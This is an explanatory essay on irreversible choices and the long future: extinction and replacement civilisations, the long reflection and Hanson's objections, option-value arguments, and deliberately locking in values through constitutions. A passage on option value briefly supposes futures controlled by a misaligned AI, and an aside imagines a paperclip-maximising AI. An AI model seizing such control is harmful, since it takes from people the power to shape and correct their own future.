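Human extinction may also not end civilisation permanently. If most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that some species would build a new civilisation before the Earth became uninhabitable. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos. On these guesses, the chance that nobody would replace humanity is at most about 50% × 50%, or 25%. As with the replanted forest, whether a new civilisation would make up for the loss depends on what one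 valued about the original.

### The long reflection

People who don't yet know what is worth aiming for could postpone any permanent choices, an approach Ord and MacAskill call the long reflection. In Ord's version, humanity first reduces the risk of existential catastrophe to a very low level, then works out what is of value, and only then tries to achieve it. He suggests that the second stage could take centuries or more. MacAskill speaks of tens of thousands of years in an interview excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection*, and elsewhere he has suggested perhaps a million. The reasoning is the same as for keeping the redwood forest, except that the delay applies to every permanent choice at once.

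Without such a delay, the choices might come too fast for anyone to think about them. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI researchers could produce a century of technological progress in under a decade. At ten times the historical speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People would not think ten times faster, so it would be as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. With so little time to think, they might have to decide what rights digital minds have and who owns the resources of space.

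The economist Robin Hanson calls the proposal a "crazy bad idea" in the title of a post. According to the excerpts in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he thinks irreversible change is ordinary. Many small local choices push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to a change that is enormously hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take far more control than preventing a nuclear war, and Hanson (2021) thinks such control should be called world government. People would also get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep the regime going forever by vetoing its end.

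The strength of this objection depends on the voting rule. Suppose 20 blocs must all agree to end the reflection, and each independently favours ending it 80% of the time. They would all agree in only 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, of votes. With one vote a century, the reflection would last another 8,700 years on average after most people wanted it to stop. If one bloc always voted against ending it, it would last forever. Simple majority rule could end the reflection almost at once, but it would also let a hasty majority end it too soon.

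The stage before the reflection has a similar problem, because making the world safe enough to reflect would require major political choices, some of which could be irreversible.

In the discussion of Hanson's post, one defender of limits would forbid only changes that nobody could reverse even in principle, and would allow those that are just very hard to reverse. Another commenter answers that at a high enough cost people can reverse almost anything short of extinction. The dispute is therefore about how costly a change must be to reverse before it is forbidden. A low limit requires Hanson's world government, while a high one forbids very little. Other commenters doubt that people would accept a limit that affected their own lives. People might, for example, have to fund research on Alzheimer's disease but ban any treatment that let them live beyond 120, until philosophers had decided whether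 a society without ageing was a good idea.

Hanson's critics rightly point out that humans lived for most of their history with very little technological change, so a slow-moving society is less alien than he implies. But no authority enforced that slowness. One commenter suggests a decades-long moratorium on the most powerful AI, which would need less enforcement and restrict fewer people.

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats the long reflection as one version of a broader aim, a society that is on course for a very good future without yet knowing what that future is. He compares it to lost hikers who climb to higher ground before choosing a direction. His provisional list of its features includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible and having enough stability that nobody can easily overturn its arrangements. The need for stability brings back Hanson's problem in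 a milder form, because somebody has to protect those arrangements from people who want to change them.

### Leaving the choice to descendants

Some people doubt that humanity's future will be good on balance, perhaps because they fear suffering on an astronomical scale. The option value argument gives even them a reason to prevent extinction, which can't be reversed. If humanity survives, later generations will know more about ethics and the world, and they can stop expanding into space or end civilisation if that turns out to be best.

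Suppose this option is worth 100 if our successors are well-motivated and nothing otherwise. If *p* is the probability that they are well-motivated, the option's expected value is 100 × *p*, which is 90 when *p* is 90%, 50 when it is 50%, and 10 when it is 10%.

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, an online essay that collects several critics' views, argues that the low figure applies in the futures that matter. People who could reflect carefully and coordinate to stop a disaster would probably not have let their world become so terrible. Suppose that good and bad futures are equally likely, and that successors are well-motivated in 90% of the good ones but only 10% of the bad ones. The option to stop is useful only in a bad future, so its value is 10 rather than the 50 suggested by the 50% average across all futures.

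The essay quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who conclude that the option value of preventing extinction is small because most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, such as a misaligned AI. Anthony DiGiovanni adds that if settlers leave for other stars before anyone has finished reflecting, the distances may prevent them from coordinating later, even if they all want to. One commenter doubts that reflective humans are safe either, since many people approve of harsh retribution or would accept enormous suffering for enormous benefits. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips might also spend a long time reflecting on their colour without questioning that goal.

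Lukas Gloor, another critic, still thinks option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important. Some risk of great suffering would remain even after careful reflection, so wise successors would have something to do. They might also discover considerations that change which dangers seem worst. His only objection is that the argument isn't strong enough to settle the priority for someone who gives little credence to the view that the future is worth having.

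The example also shows where effort would help most. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving and successors have a 10% chance of being well-motivated, the option is worth 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 = 9. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.1, while raising the chance of good motivation by one point adds 0.9. These figures leave out everything else that makes survival valuable. The essay similarly concludes that some resources should go towards making the future better if humanity survives, though it does not suggest making extinction more likely.

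### Locking some things in on purpose

If later generations might be worse than the present one, people today may be tempted to make some decisions for them. MacAskill observes that refusing to lock in any values can look reckless, because a democracy that leaves every option open also allows for a fascist takeover. He adds that a fascist could use the same reasoning to guard against democracy.

Constitutions already fix values on a small scale. Germany's, adopted in 1949, forbids any amendment that would affect its guarantee of human dignity. In March 1861 the US Congress approved the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred any later amendment that let Congress abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and slavery ended four years later. If it had been ratified and an AGI had enforced it, it might still be in force.

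Whether to make a rule permanent depends on the risk that later people would wrongly repeal it and the risk that the rule itself is wrong. Suppose either mistake would do 60 units of harm. If a ban on torture has a 20% chance of being wrongly repealed and a 1% chance of being wrong, making it permanent avoids 12 units of expected harm and creates 0.6. For a complete economic system, the chance that today's design is wrong might be 70%, so making it permanent would create 42 units of expected harm. Bans on atrocities are therefore the best candidates, since few people expect to regret them and they leave nearly every other choice open.

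Even such a ban could go wrong in its details. A permanent rule against torturing humans might leave out digital minds that can suffer. That omission would be permanent if nobody had the power to reinterpret the rule, but someone with that power might be able to stretch it. MacAskill also warns that a commitment to a few minimal norms could lead step by step to a far more thorough lock-in. The machinery that prevents torture everywhere could also prevent other things.

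A less drastic method is to make the ban harder to lift, but not impossible. Suppose each generation has an independent 20% chance of wrongly wanting to lift it. If one generation can lift the ban alone, it lasts five generations on average before being wrongly lifted. If two generations in a row must agree, it lasts 30, and if three must agree, 155. Under the three-generation rule, a repeal that every generation supported for good reasons would still take only three generations. The rule would also need an enforcer, but the enforcer would have to let the ban end once a third generation in a row voted to lift it.
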